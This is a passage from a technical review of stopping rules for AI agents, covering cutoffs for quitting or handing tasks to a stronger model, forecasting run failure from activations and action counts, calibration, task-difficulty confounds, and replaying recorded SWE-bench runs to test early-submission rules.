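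Ferguson's chapter applies the rule to proofreading, which resembles looking for bugs. Each reading costs money, and so does each misprint left in the text. The editor should stop when the number of misprints expected from another reading falls below the cost of a reading divided by the cost of a missed misprint. In one version, the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, and each reading catches every remaining misprint with the same known probability. The number caught so far then carries no information about how many are left. If the editor expects 10 misprints, catches half of those remaining each time, and pays as much for a reading as for one missed misprint, the best plan is to stop after three readings, however many misprints they catch. The option to decide later is worth nothing in this case, because a fixed limit is as good as any adaptive rule.

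The one-step rule fails when h rises as the agent works. Suppose the agent must spend 10 steps reading code before it can solve anything, after which h is 0.05 as before. The first step can't succeed, so an agent that looks one step ahead quits immediately and gets 0. Reading the code and then searching for up to 28 steps is worth 0.165 − 0.10, or about 0.065. A fishing problem in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* has the same structure. The angler pays for time and earns a reward for each fish. Looking a moment ahead gives the best stopping time if the chance of catching any particular remaining fish falls over time, but not if it rises.

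Coding runs often start this way, with searching and reading before any edit, so a one-step rule is most likely to go wrong at the beginning. Its only possible mistake is to recommend stopping too early. If taking one more step and then stopping beats stopping now, the agent has a plan that is better than quitting, so continuing is right. Looking two or three steps ahead corrects some of these mistakes. The several-box search with an unreachable place needs a longer lookahead. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* proves that, under a condition on the penalty for giving up, looking as many steps ahead as there are boxes is enough.

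### Cutoffs for handing over to a stronger model

Shaikh applies the full stopping problem to a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one while it is still writing an answer. A wrong answer costs L and a right one earns nothing extra. Handing over costs g, and the stronger model is right with probability m, so handing over has the payoff a = −g − (1 − m)L. With R = 0, the finish-or-quit formula becomes

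m − g/L + cK/L.

If the small model's only alternative is to finish the answer, it should hand over when its probability of solving the task is below this cutoff. Shaikh calls the cutoff "myopic", although it takes the whole rest of the answer into account. Ferguson's chapter uses "myopic" for a rule that considers only one step ahead. Both rules leave out the chance to decide again later.

Shaikh then proves that the best policy with that chance included is still a cutoff on the solve probability, though the cutoff can differ from step to step. The proof assumes that successive signals are independent given the outcome and come from the same distribution throughout. Under this assumption, a higher p now makes a higher p at the next step more likely. Working back from the last step, Shaikh shows that the value of continuing never falls as p rises, while the value of handing over stays the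 same. Handing over is therefore better below some level of p, and continuing is better above it.

The cutoffs needn't rise or fall steadily over the run. Shaikh claimed in an earlier draft that they always rise, but withdrew the claim after finding a counterexample. The cost of the remaining tokens raises early cutoffs, while the option to wait lowers them. In Shaikh's simulation of 40-token answers with cheap tokens, the best cutoff starts at 0.02, rises slowly to 0.08, and jumps to 0.75 at the last token, when no more evidence can arrive. With tokens ten times as expensive, the best cutoff is close to 1 for the first 20 tokens, falls to about 0.2 near the 37th, and rises to about 0.3 by the 39th.

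In the cheap-token simulation, the small model is right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. A wrong answer costs 1, handing over costs 0.15, and each token costs 0.002. The last column of the table below shows the total cost of wrong answers, computing and handing over.

| Policy | Right answers | Compute cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hand over | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Finish-or-quit cutoff | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
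| Constant cutoff, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Best cutoff for each step | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The finish-or-quit cutoff starts at 0.83, above the initial belief of 0.60, and 62% of the tasks go to the stronger model after a single token. Waiting a little longer would have shown that many of them were going well. But a constant cutoff, tuned on the simulation, gives nearly all of the benefit of waiting. Shaikh acknowledges that the accuracies above 90% are partly an artefact, because the simulated stronger model does equally well on easy and hard tasks.

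### What errors in the solve probability cost

All these results assume that the agent knows p. Shaikh also bounds the regret, which is how much the agent loses by acting on an estimate of p instead of the true value. For an agent that uses the finish-or-quit cutoff to choose between finishing and handing over, the expected regret is at most L times the average error in the estimate. The agent loses only when the true p and the estimate fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, and near the cutoff the two choices are worth almost the same. When a right answer also earns R, the multiplier is R + L, so in the running example an average error of 0.1 gives an expected regret of at most 0.2 per decision.

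The bound takes this simple form only at that cutoff. At other cutoffs, a tiny error in the estimate of p can add a lot to the expected cost. In Shaikh's example, the agent has reached the end of its answer and uses a cutoff of 0.5 when the right one is 0.75. The true p is 0.49, but the estimate is 0.51, so the agent submits. Submitting has an expected cost of 0.51 and handing over has a cost of 0.25, so an error of 0.02 in the estimate raises the expected cost by 0.26.

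Good calibration alone doesn't make the estimates useful. An estimator is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the runs it gives a 60% chance of success do succeed. One that gives every run the average success rate is calibrated, but its estimates don't show which runs are more likely to succeed. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), which penalizes both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between runs.

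Shaikh's main practical conclusion is that better estimates matter more than a better decision rule. Bad estimates did hurt performance in the simulation. When 30% of the failing answers produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model handed over fewer tasks although it needed more help. But the bound covers only the choice between finishing and handing over, not the option to wait. The decision rule can also matter a great deal, at least when the alternative ignores the value of waiting. In the simulation, changing the rule while keeping the beliefs exact cut the total cost from 0.195 to 0.151.

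### A test on short programming problems

Shaikh tested the idea on 257 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, using two real models, with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B handing over to the 7B version. The small model solved 62.3% of the problems and the larger one 80.9%. The larger model solved 54 of the 97 problems that the small one failed, so even perfect decisions about when to hand over could not have raised accuracy above 83.3%. A simple statistical model estimated p from running averages of three measures of the small model's certainty about each token.

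One of the three predictions Shaikh published before running the test was that handing a task from the small model to the large one partway through an answer would beat other ways of choosing between them for the same compute. To reach about 75% accuracy, this policy generated 30% fewer tokens than one that let the small model finish every answer and then handed over the least certain ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, it handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. The prediction also covered a router that picks a model before any writing starts, but the test did not include one. The test measured compute by counting tokens from the 7B and 1.5B models equally, so the finding that the policy used no more compute than the small model alone is too favourable.

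Another prediction was that the estimates would get better at separating successes from failures as the answer went on, and they did. The chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure rose from 0.51 near the start, hardly better than a coin toss, to 0.76 at the end. In this case, a policy that stops early has to act on weaker evidence than one that waits. The remaining prediction, that the advantage over other methods shrinks as calibration gets worse, has not been tested on real models.

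The test supports monitoring a model while it writes, but its policy used a constant cutoff, so it doesn't show that the step-by-step cutoffs from the backward calculation work better. The test is also small and comes from an unreviewed preprint. It used one pair of models with one run per task, and the small model wrote each answer in a single pass, without running commands.

### Quitting when tokens are free

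Davidov and colleagues' rule quits as soon as the chance of success falls below a threshold *a*. It doesn't account for the price of tokens or the option to wait. They prove that, if the model's estimate of this chance is exact, the rule never does worse than either always finishing or checking only once, before the first token.

If runs can recover, the guarantee is weaker against a single later check by an amount called the expected recovery surplus. Some runs that the rule has already abandoned would have been back above a, the value of quitting, at the later check. The surplus is how far above a they would have been, averaged over all runs, with every other run counted as zero. Suppose quitting is worth 0.4 and the chance of success is now 0.3. The next stretch of reasoning will raise that chance to 0.9 with probability one third, and otherwise lower it to 0. Waiting and then choosing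 is worth one third of 0.9 plus two thirds of 0.4, or about 0.57. The recovery surplus is the difference between this and the 0.4 from quitting now, or about 0.17.

If tokens are free and quitting earns the same reward, a, at any time, a model that has accurate estimates of its chance of success can write the whole answer before deciding whether to submit it. Quitting at that point still earns a, and the model has at least as much evidence as before. For a fixed model, waiting until the end therefore never does worse than quitting earlier, and it does better whenever some abandoned runs would have recovered.

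Davidov and colleagues nevertheless prove that their rule is optimal among all policies that can quit. The two results are compatible because the proof assumes that the underlying model is itself optimal. Such a model always writes the best answer still available to it, so its chance of success on a given problem stays at either 1 or 0 throughout the answer. Waiting therefore provides no new evidence, and a policy loses nothing by quitting a hopeless problem immediately. The theorem doesn't apply to Phi-3 on OlympiadBench, the set of olympiad problems in their tests.

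Another of their results limits how much the rule can gain over always finishing. A run that first drops below a was at or above a one token earlier, so quitting then gains at most the size of the last drop. If no token changes the chance of success by more than 0.01, runs abandoned after the first token gain at most 0.01 each on average. When the chance of success changes gradually, most of the benefit of quitting early must come from the tokens saved, which their objective doesn't count.

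The experiments did show that useful evidence arrives while the model is answering. The estimates came from a small neural network that reads the model's internal state at every token. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B normally got 43% of the problems right. When it could abandon 90% of them, it got 91% of the rest right, compared with 75% for the best baseline, and the gap was larger for Phi-3. Each baseline checked only once, either before the first token or at token 100. None checked the finished answer, so the experiments did not test the policy that does at least as well as any other when tokens are free.

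When models abandoned 10% of the problems, the rule saved 63–86% as many tokens as a check before the first token, and when they abandoned 90%, it saved 92–95% as many. Whether those savings justify quitting early depends on how much the compute costs relative to the reward for a correct answer. In the example with the recovering run, quitting at once is right only if the next stretch of reasoning costs more than 0.17, about a sixth of that reward.

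## Forecasting failure from an unfinished run

The cutoffs derived so far treat the solve probability p as known. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate it from the prefix, which is everything observed in the run up to the current step. The forecaster can use counts of the agent's actions, the text of its commands and their output, the model's activations, or the agent's own estimate of its chances. For the first three, researchers collect finished runs, cut them off at different steps, and fit a statistical model that predicts the final outcome from the prefix.

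### Counts and text

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecaster meant to make benchmarking cheaper. It follows an agent through a task, stops the run once the outcome looks certain, and records the predicted outcome as the score. Its inputs include the number of file views, edits and tests so far, the time since the last edit, how often the agent repeats itself, and whether the number of failing tests is falling. It also uses the text of the task, the commands and the output, compressed into 320 numbers. Two sets of decision trees estimate the probabilities of success and failure from these inputs, and the run ends when either probability reaches a threshold.

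On SWE-bench Verified, Shi and colleagues tested the forecaster on each of 16 agents after training it on runs by the other 15. With both thresholds at 0.95, it stopped 35% of the runs, predicted the outcomes of 95% of those correctly, and saved 26% of all steps. Only the failure forecasts matter to an agent deciding whether to quit. They stopped 14% of the runs and saved 15% of the steps. Of the runs they stopped, 96.7% would have failed, so about one in 200 of all runs was a false abort. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 doubled the steps saved by failure forecasts to 30%, but raised false aborts to about one run in 27.

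Total savings fell from 26% to 16% when the counts were removed, but barely changed when the text was removed. A small language model fine-tuned to judge the raw text saved 18% of the steps, but it needs a model call at every step, which offsets part of the savings.

Some of the forecaster's inputs compare the files, functions and tests the agent has touched with those in the reference solution, the patch a human developer wrote for the same issue. These inputs are available only on a benchmark, because nobody has that patch in deployment. The forecaster can do without them, since savings were still 25% when they were left out.

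The training data are a bigger problem. The forecaster wasn't trained on the test agent's runs, but the other 15 agents had attempted the same 500 tasks, so it could learn which tasks agents usually fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed method can't count on having other agents' runs.

### Activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe, a linear classifier, to the activations at the end of each action an agent takes. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in the crafting game TextCraft and the simulated online shop WebShop, with 800 recorded runs for each combination of model and environment.

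A probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. After one round of TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86. A classifier that used only behaviour, such as output length and the number of error messages, was barely better than chance in the first round.

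To turn the scores into a stopping rule, Ruan and colleagues choose what share of successful episodes must survive every check. The checks come after each of the first six rounds, each with its own threshold. The researchers search 46,656 combinations of thresholds, discard those that lose too many successes on validation tasks, and pick the one that saves the most tokens. At 90% survival, the rule saved 60.2% of generated tokens in the best TextCraft setting, 54.9% in the best WebShop setting, and 24.7% in the weakest of the six settings. At 95% survival, the savings in the best TextCraft and WebShop settings fell to 45.0% and 41.5%.

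Losing a tenth of the successes to save 60% of the tokens is worthwhile only if compute is expensive relative to the value of a solved task. Suppose half of all runs succeed, a solved task is worth $100, and a failure costs nothing beyond its compute. False aborts then lose an average of $5 per run, and the savings cover this only if a full run costs more than about $8, or 8% of the task's value. If a full run costs $3.30, the rule loses $5 to save about $2.

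These episodes were also short, at most 20 rounds, and none involved coding. The savings come from recorded episodes. A developer who rents a closed model usually can't see its activations. In a harder environment of simulated household tasks, the rule saved 10.7% at 95% survival with Qwen-2.5-7B and between 1% and 4% with the smallest model.

### Why false aborts accumulate

A successful run has to pass every check, so a small error rate at each one can add up to a large loss. Ruan and colleagues give the example of two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs. Together they pass 98% if they wrongly stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. If a coding run had 50 steps and a check at each step wrongly stopped 1% of successful runs, about 61% would survive if the errors were independent. In practice, the checks tend to make errors on the same runs, so the loss is smaller.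 Its size can't be calculated from the error rate of a single check, and has to be measured by applying the whole sequence of checks to complete runs.

Checking at several points in a run is still worthwhile. In the TextCraft setting where the full sequence of checks saved 60.2% of tokens, the best single-check rule saved 40.1%. In the WebShop setting where the full sequence saved 54.9%, the best single-check rule saved 8.3%. Signs of failure appear in the first round of some runs and the third round of others, and a single check can be timed for only one of those rounds.

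A developer who wants to guarantee a survival rate needs data that wasn't used to choose the thresholds. Suppose the rule lets all n successful runs in a new sample continue. If its true survival rate were only 99%, this would happen with probability 0.99 to the power n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. The developer therefore needs at least 299 successful runs to guarantee a 99% survival rate with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 149 successful runs for a 98% guarantee and 29 for 90%.

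These are minimums, and a better probe can't reduce them. One false abort in the sample raises the requirement for 99% from 299 to 473. Only successful runs count, so an agent that solves a fifth of its tasks needs about 1,500 runs to produce 299 successes. The guarantee no longer holds when the developer changes the model or the kind of task.

### Asking the agent

The easiest forecaster to build is a prompt that asks the agent whether it can still finish the task within its budget. *BAGEN* tested this with five models on SWE-bench, a puzzle game, a search task and a warehouse simulation. The researchers recorded complete runs, then asked the same model the question at each turn of the recording. Stopping when the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are a smaller share of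 the tokens used across all runs, which include successful ones.

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, and weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. In runs that would fail, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they predicted failure only in the final fifth. Stopping that late could hardly save 28% of a run's tokens, so the models probably predicted failure earlier in some of the settings where the savings were measured.

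No model was good at detecting failure on SWE-bench. Models were scored on both the share of their "impossible" answers that were correct and the share of failing cases they labeled "impossible". Gemini 3.1 Pro had a combined score of 52%, Claude Opus 4.7 had 49%, and GPT-5.2 Instant had 21%. Opus solved the most tasks (72%), but across environments a model's success rate was a poor guide to how well it judged feasibility. Each SWE-bench figure comes from only 64 runs, and the models had not been trained to make these judgments.

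A harder test is whether a model can tell its correct attempts from its incorrect ones on the same problem. *ReasonOps* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.512 for models that reread their own reasoning and judged whether the answer was correct. They answered "correct" about equally often for right and wrong attempts.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

Apart from that last figure, these results mix runs of different tasks, so a forecaster can do well by separating hard tasks from easy ones, with no information about how the current run is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two issues from Django, a Python web framework. An agent attempted each issue ten times. It solved the first issue nine times and the second issue once. A forecaster that gives every run of the first issue a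 10% chance of failure, and every run of the second a 90% chance, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either issue its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten runs get the same forecast.

The usual AUROC pools all tasks. It is a weighted average of two others:

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks).

The weight w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs come from the same task and model. It is 18% in the Django example but tiny in a collection of thousands of tasks. In the 80,036 runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, by three Llama 3 models using the SWE-agent scaffolding, w is 0.025%. Improving from chance to perfect ranking within these same-task, same-model pairs would raise a forecaster's pooled score there by about 0.0001.

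They therefore measured within-task discrimination, the AUROC for runs of the same task by the same model. The second set of runs in the table is 67,074 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much stronger model, using the OpenHands scaffolding.

| Forecaster | Runs | Pooled | Within task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's past failure rate only | Llama 3 | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Counts and text, 5 turns | Llama 3 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
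| Counts and text, 20 turns | Llama 3 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Counts and text, 2–20 turns | Qwen3-Coder | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| EarlyEval, before the first step | Qwen3-Coder | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |

Over the first five steps, the EarlyEval forecaster's within-task scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.52. At the end of the run, its within-task score was still below 0.58, although its pooled score had reached 0.77. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also rebuilt Automata, which has one of the highest published scores, and measured a within-task score of 0.507 after one turn.

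Their activation results conflict with the impression given by TextCraft. Two open models attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times each, and linear probes on their activations had average scores of 0.513 and 0.509 within tasks over the first ten turns. The first model's data were sufficient to detect a score of about 0.554, so a strong signal is unlikely, though a weak one may exist. The same activations identified the repository almost perfectly. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe only on tasks outside its training data, but a probe can still learn what hard tasks look like and recognize new ones. Their probe scores and token savings pool different tasks, so some of the savings may come from giving up on hard tasks.

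The size of the models may be another reason for the difference. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested 17 models on a set of assistant tasks and found that the weakest model's failures were easy to predict. The forecasts had a within-task score of 0.832 for that model, but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Strong agents may fail in less obvious ways. Forecasts also improve as a run goes on. Among Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

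Some published forecasts look better than they are because they use information from the future. Researchers often test a forecaster after the first 25% of a run, but nobody knows where that point is until the run ends. The rebuilt Automata scored 0.630 at this checkpoint and 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it about as much of the run.

### The same confound in mathematics

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern when language models reason about mathematics. He used a public collection of 128 problems, each with 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model, and fitted a probe to the model's activations four tokens into each attempt. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at all the problems were pooled, in line with an earlier published result, but 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem.

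Bulut then tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts success. For 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, he scored each attempt by how often the other attempts at its problem succeeded. This method reached 0.873 without using the text of the problem or the solution, within the range reported for probes of internal activations. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) finds a similar but smaller gap for a measure of how certain a model is of each token, which reached 0.801 for attempts at different questions and 0.583 for attempts at the same question.

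The activations did contain a little information about the individual attempt. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before fitting the probe, the score within problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of these, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, apparently because the model answered without working through the problem.

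When several models attempt the same tasks, differences in their ability are another confound. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) shows that a forecaster can reach 0.715 while treating every task as equally hard, because it still accounts for which agents are better. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, controlled for both confounds in runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. A difficulty score based on 16 other models reached 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for forecasters that used the first 20 steps of the run. Adding those forecasters to the difficulty score and the model's name did not measurably improve predictions.

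Each model in that comparison attempted each issue once, so the comparison gives little evidence about repeated runs by one model. It also comes from the same university group as the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, and neither preprint tested every kind of forecaster. Bulut's independent result makes it less likely that the pattern results only from one group's methods.

### Which forecast each decision needs

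A forecast of difficulty can still be useful. The finish-or-quit cutoff applies to p in the same way whether p is low because the task is hard or because the run is going badly. If agents solve a task 5% of the time and the cutoff is 0.65, quitting is right even if the run is going no worse than usual. But a forecast based only on difficulty could often have been used to reject the task before the run started. Forecasting during the run is worth the compute only if the first few steps reveal something about the task that its description didn't.

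Restarting requires a different comparison. Let p₀ be the chance that a fresh run of the same task succeeds, and N the number of steps it takes. Finishing the current run is worth p(R + L) − L − cK, and a cold restart, which throws the current run away and begins again, is worth p₀(R + L) − L − cN. The restart is better when

p₀ − p > c(N − K)/(R + L).

A difficult task lowers both p and p₀. A forecaster that uses only the task's difficulty assigns them the same value, so the left side is zero and restarting is never the better choice. The agent would spend compute repeating steps it has already taken, without improving its chance of success. Only evidence that this run is worse than a typical run of the same task can justify a restart.

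Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time in 40 steps, with the payoffs of the running example. An alarm after 10 steps flags 30% of the failing runs and 20% of the successful ones, a within-task AUROC of 0.55. Of 100 runs, it flags 6 failures and 16 successes, so a flagged run still has a 73% chance of success. Finishing a flagged run is worth about 0.15, and restarting is worth 0.20. The gain of 0.05 applies to fewer than a quarter of the runs, so it averages about 0.01 per run. If the same alarm came after 20 steps, finishing would be worth about 0.25, more than restarting.

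The evidence needed for other decisions follows from what the agent could do instead:

| Decision | What to compare | Is task difficulty enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Give up on the task | p with the cutoff | Yes |
| Restart the same task | p with a fresh run's chance | No |
| Hand over to another model | p with that model's chance on this task | Only if known for both models |
| Choose the next task | Chance of success per token | Yes |

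Shi and Assunção show that a difficulty score can badly mislead an agent that restarts. Suppose half of all issues are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a rate of 10%. Nine in ten failures then occur on hard issues, where a second attempt succeeds only 10% of the time. An alarm based on difficulty flags these failures but misses the ones on easy issues, which a second attempt would fix 90% of the time.

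Restarting could help because the same model can get different outcomes on the same issue. In repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to these differences between runs. Only 4.6% came from one model being better suited to a particular issue. Picking the better model for each issue, based on past runs on that issue, gained 0.09 percentage points over always using the better model overall. The forecasters therefore struggle to predict the variation that a restart could exploit, and little of the variation would help in choosing between models.

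Partial work also counts against restarting, through N − K. Bulut compared continuing from a half-written solution with starting again, using the same total number of tokens. Continuing had the higher success rate in all nine cases where he could match the budgets exactly. In these cases, continuing already succeeded most of the time, so this selection favours continuing. Starting again usually caught up when given a larger budget, so the earlier work had mostly saved tokens.

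When tokens are limited, abandoning a run also frees compute for other tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this with recorded SWE-bench runs. With 2 million tokens, a policy that used a similar model's results to favour tasks likely to succeed with few tokens solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for a policy that took the tasks in turn. In another set of runs, adding an alarm after five turns to such a policy slightly reduced the number of tasks solved, though the differences were within the range of chance. Simulated alarms began to help only when their within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million.

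Those thresholds are far above the scores of real alarms at that stage, but they depend on the budget and on having a good list of alternative tasks, which a developer with a single bug to fix doesn't have. In the restart example, an alarm at 0.55 brought a small gain because the reward was large relative to the compute.

### Good rankings and wrong probabilities

Forecasts used with a cutoff must be calibrated as well as correctly ranked. Even a perfect AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a forecaster halves every predicted probability of success, its AUROC stays the same, but an agent that quits when the probability is below 0.65 will quit every run.

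To see how much this matters, take a run of 40 steps in the running example. The finish-or-quit cutoff is 0.70 at the start and falls by 0.005 with each step. Suppose the evidence goes steadily against the agent, and the true solve probability falls from 0.80 by 0.015 per step. The two lines meet after 10 steps, at 0.65, and the agent should quit there. A forecaster with a constant error moves that point:

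| Forecast | Agent quits after | True solve probability then |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 steps | 0.65 |
| 0.10 too high | 20 steps | 0.50 |
| 0.20 too high | 30 steps | 0.35 |
| 0.10 too low | 0 steps | 0.80 |

A forecast of success that is 0.10 too high doubles the length of the failing run and wastes 0.10 in compute. One that is 0.10 too low stops the agent before it starts, although the run was worth 0.20 at that point. If the error is the same for every run, all four forecasters rank runs at a given step identically and so have the same AUROC.

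An agent's optimism about its own run, as in *BAGEN*, has the effect shown in the second and third rows. Other forecasters are overconfident in both directions and push probabilities too far toward 0 or 1. For example, a forecaster that doubles the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), reports 0.69 when the true probability is 0.60, and 0.31 when it is 0.40. With 30 steps left and a cutoff of 0.65, the agent then wrongly continues if the true probability is between 0.58 and 0.65. Below 0.58, the forecast is still wrong, but the agent correctly stops.

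Calibration errors are fairly easy to correct. The EarlyEval forecaster uses Platt scaling, which fits a straight line to the log-odds on runs held out from training and replaces each probability with the one on the line. As Shi and colleagues note, this leaves the ranking of the runs unchanged. It therefore can't make a forecaster better at distinguishing runs of the same task that will succeed from those that will fail. The correction also has to hold at every step where the agent might quit, because a forecast of 0.6 may be accurate at step 5 but much too high at step 40, when most of the easy successes have already finished.

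A forecaster can get better at ranking runs without giving more accurate probabilities. For the assistant tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared forecasts by Brier score, where lower is better. Predicting the overall failure rate of 58% for every run would score about 0.24. A forecaster that used only the current run scored 0.211, and one that used only the outcomes of the same model's other runs of the same task scored 0.103. Combining the two raised the pooled AUROC, which measures ranking, from 0.894 to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103.

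## Replaying recorded runs to test stopping rules

An agent with accurate forecasts may still gain nothing by acting on them. The test that uses the least compute is to apply a stopping rule to runs that have already finished. Suppose a rule would have ended a recorded 60-step run at step 25. The recording contains how much compute the first 25 steps used and the outcome the agent reached by going on, so anyone can work out what the rule would have saved and lost.

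### Why replay works, and where it doesn't

A rule that only ends runs changes nothing before the stop, so the agent sees the same inputs up to that point with or without the rule. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang and colleagues give the conditions under which replay produces the same distribution of patches and costs as applying the rule live. The recording must contain all the information the rule uses, the state of the patch at every step, and the token counts. The rule must also not affect the agent or its environment until it ends the run.

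A stopping rule that submits the current patch is harder to replay than one that aborts. An abort leaves no patch to score, but a submitted patch needs a test result, and a recording normally includes one only for the final patch. Yang and colleagues therefore reran the recorded commands in a sandbox, saved the patch after each one, and ran the hidden tests on every distinct version. In newer runs, they saved the patches as the agent worked. The data cover about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. In 4,009 of the 4,012 runs they checked, the replayed final patch matched the recorded one, although this doesn't prove that every earlier state matched too.

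Replay is also far more precise than a live comparison. The same agent often gets different outcomes on the same task by luck, which adds noise when runs with the rule are compared to separate runs without it. In replay, each run is its own control, so the difference in outcome is exactly zero whenever the rule doesn't fire or the patch doesn't change after it fires. Yang and colleagues calculate that, with two runs per task, detecting a 2-point change in the solve rate takes 56 tasks by replay and 1,184 live, which is more than the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

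If a collection has several runs of each task, replay can also test cold restarts by using another recorded run of the same task as the fresh attempt. Restarts that keep the agent's edits must be tested in live trials, because no recorded run began from those edits.

Live runs are also needed to test anything that changes the agent's behaviour before it stops, such as a new prompt, a budget warning or fine-tuning. If a recorded run hit its own step limit, there is no way to know what would have happened with more steps. Researchers who try many rules on the same recordings will find one that looks good by chance, so they need to test the chosen rule on runs they didn't use to choose it.

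### What a rule with perfect hindsight would save

Yang and colleagues define the value of a run as

U = λQ − cost,

where Q is 1 if the submitted patch passes the hidden tests and 0 otherwise, and λ is the value of a solved task. They measure both λ and the cost in fresh input tokens, usually counting a cached token as 0.1 and an output token as 4. In the terms used for Chow's rule, λ is R, and both L and a are zero, so a wrong patch costs nothing beyond its compute.

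They then calculated how much an imaginary rule could save if it could use the hidden-test result for every patch in the run. This rule ends a successful run as soon as the patch is correct, and any other run after the first command. The agent never solves fewer tasks under this rule than it would by running to the end. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold in which the model works only through command-line instructions, the rule would save 75% of the cost. Ending successful runs sooner accounts for 39 percentage points of that saving, and abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed accounts for the other 36.

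Submitting finished work and aborting a hopeless task are different decisions. Yang and colleagues call giving up early the larger open problem, since no real agent can reliably predict after one command that it will fail.

An agent that knows only how hard the task is may still be able to gain some of the 36 points. When the first run of a task failed, a second run also failed 84% of the time. An agent could avoid many of these failures by declining the task. To avoid the others, it would need evidence that the particular run had gone wrong.

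### Stopping because the patch is finished

Qwen3.6-27B often keeps working after its own tests pass. In mini-SWE-agent, a self-test passed in 60% of its runs. The agent then issued 18 more commands on average, mostly to run further tests, write new test scripts and clean up. This extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of them the agent submitted the patch it already had. A hindsight rule that could stop only when a self-test had just passed would have saved 25% of the cost of all runs.

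The main practical rule submits the patch once self-tests have passed twice without any change to the patch in between. Yang and colleagues designed it on one set of runs and then tested it on others:

| Runs | Cost saved | Change in solve rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Design set, 712 runs | 17.5% | +0.7 |
| New tasks, 230 runs | 23.1% | −1.7 |
| New repositories, 156 runs | 17.6% | −1.3 |
| Replication, 386 runs | 22.8% | −1.0 |

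The replication used fresh runs of the same tasks as the two rows above it. Before running it, the researchers had fixed a non-inferiority test, under which they would conclude that the rule loses at most 2 points only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lay above −2. The estimate is −1.0, but the interval extends below −2, so the replication doesn't establish that the loss is at most 2 points.

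In an earlier analysis of the same runs, the rule passed the test with an estimated loss of zero. That analysis missed edits the agent had staged (marked for inclusion in its next commit), so some final patches looked empty and were counted as failures. This understated how often running to the end succeeded, which made the rule look harmless.

Whether a 1-point loss is acceptable depends on λ. On another set of tasks, the same agent's runs averaged 175,000 tokens in the units above. A 22.8% saving on that average is about 40,000 tokens per run, while losing one success per hundred runs loses 0.01λ per run. The rule is therefore worth using if a solved task is worth less than about 4 million tokens, which is $40 at $10 per million tokens and $4 at $1 per million.

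Yang and colleagues split the change in the solve rate into three factors:

change = −(firing rate) × (share of stopped runs whose patch changes later) × (net repair per change).

Net repair is the share of later patch changes that turn a wrong patch into a right one, minus the share that do the reverse. In SWE-agent, the rule fired in 88% of runs, the patch later changed in 40% of those, and net repair was 0.08. Stopping therefore lowered the success rate by 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or 2.8 percentage points. In mini-SWE-agent, net repair was similar, at 0.07, but the patch later changed in only 10% of stopped runs. The loss there was 0.3 points over all runs, including those used to design the rule.

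The product of the last two factors is the average of p − q from the earlier comparison between submitting now and continuing. Further work raised the chance of success by about 3.2 points in SWE-agent and 0.7 in mini-SWE-agent. The rule saved 54% of the cost in SWE-agent, so it may still be worth using there if solved tasks have a low value. If they are worth more, the agent should wait for further passes. Each additional pass, up to the fourth, was worth waiting for only when λ was above a threshold, which ranged from 0.8 to 8.4 million tokens depending on the pass.

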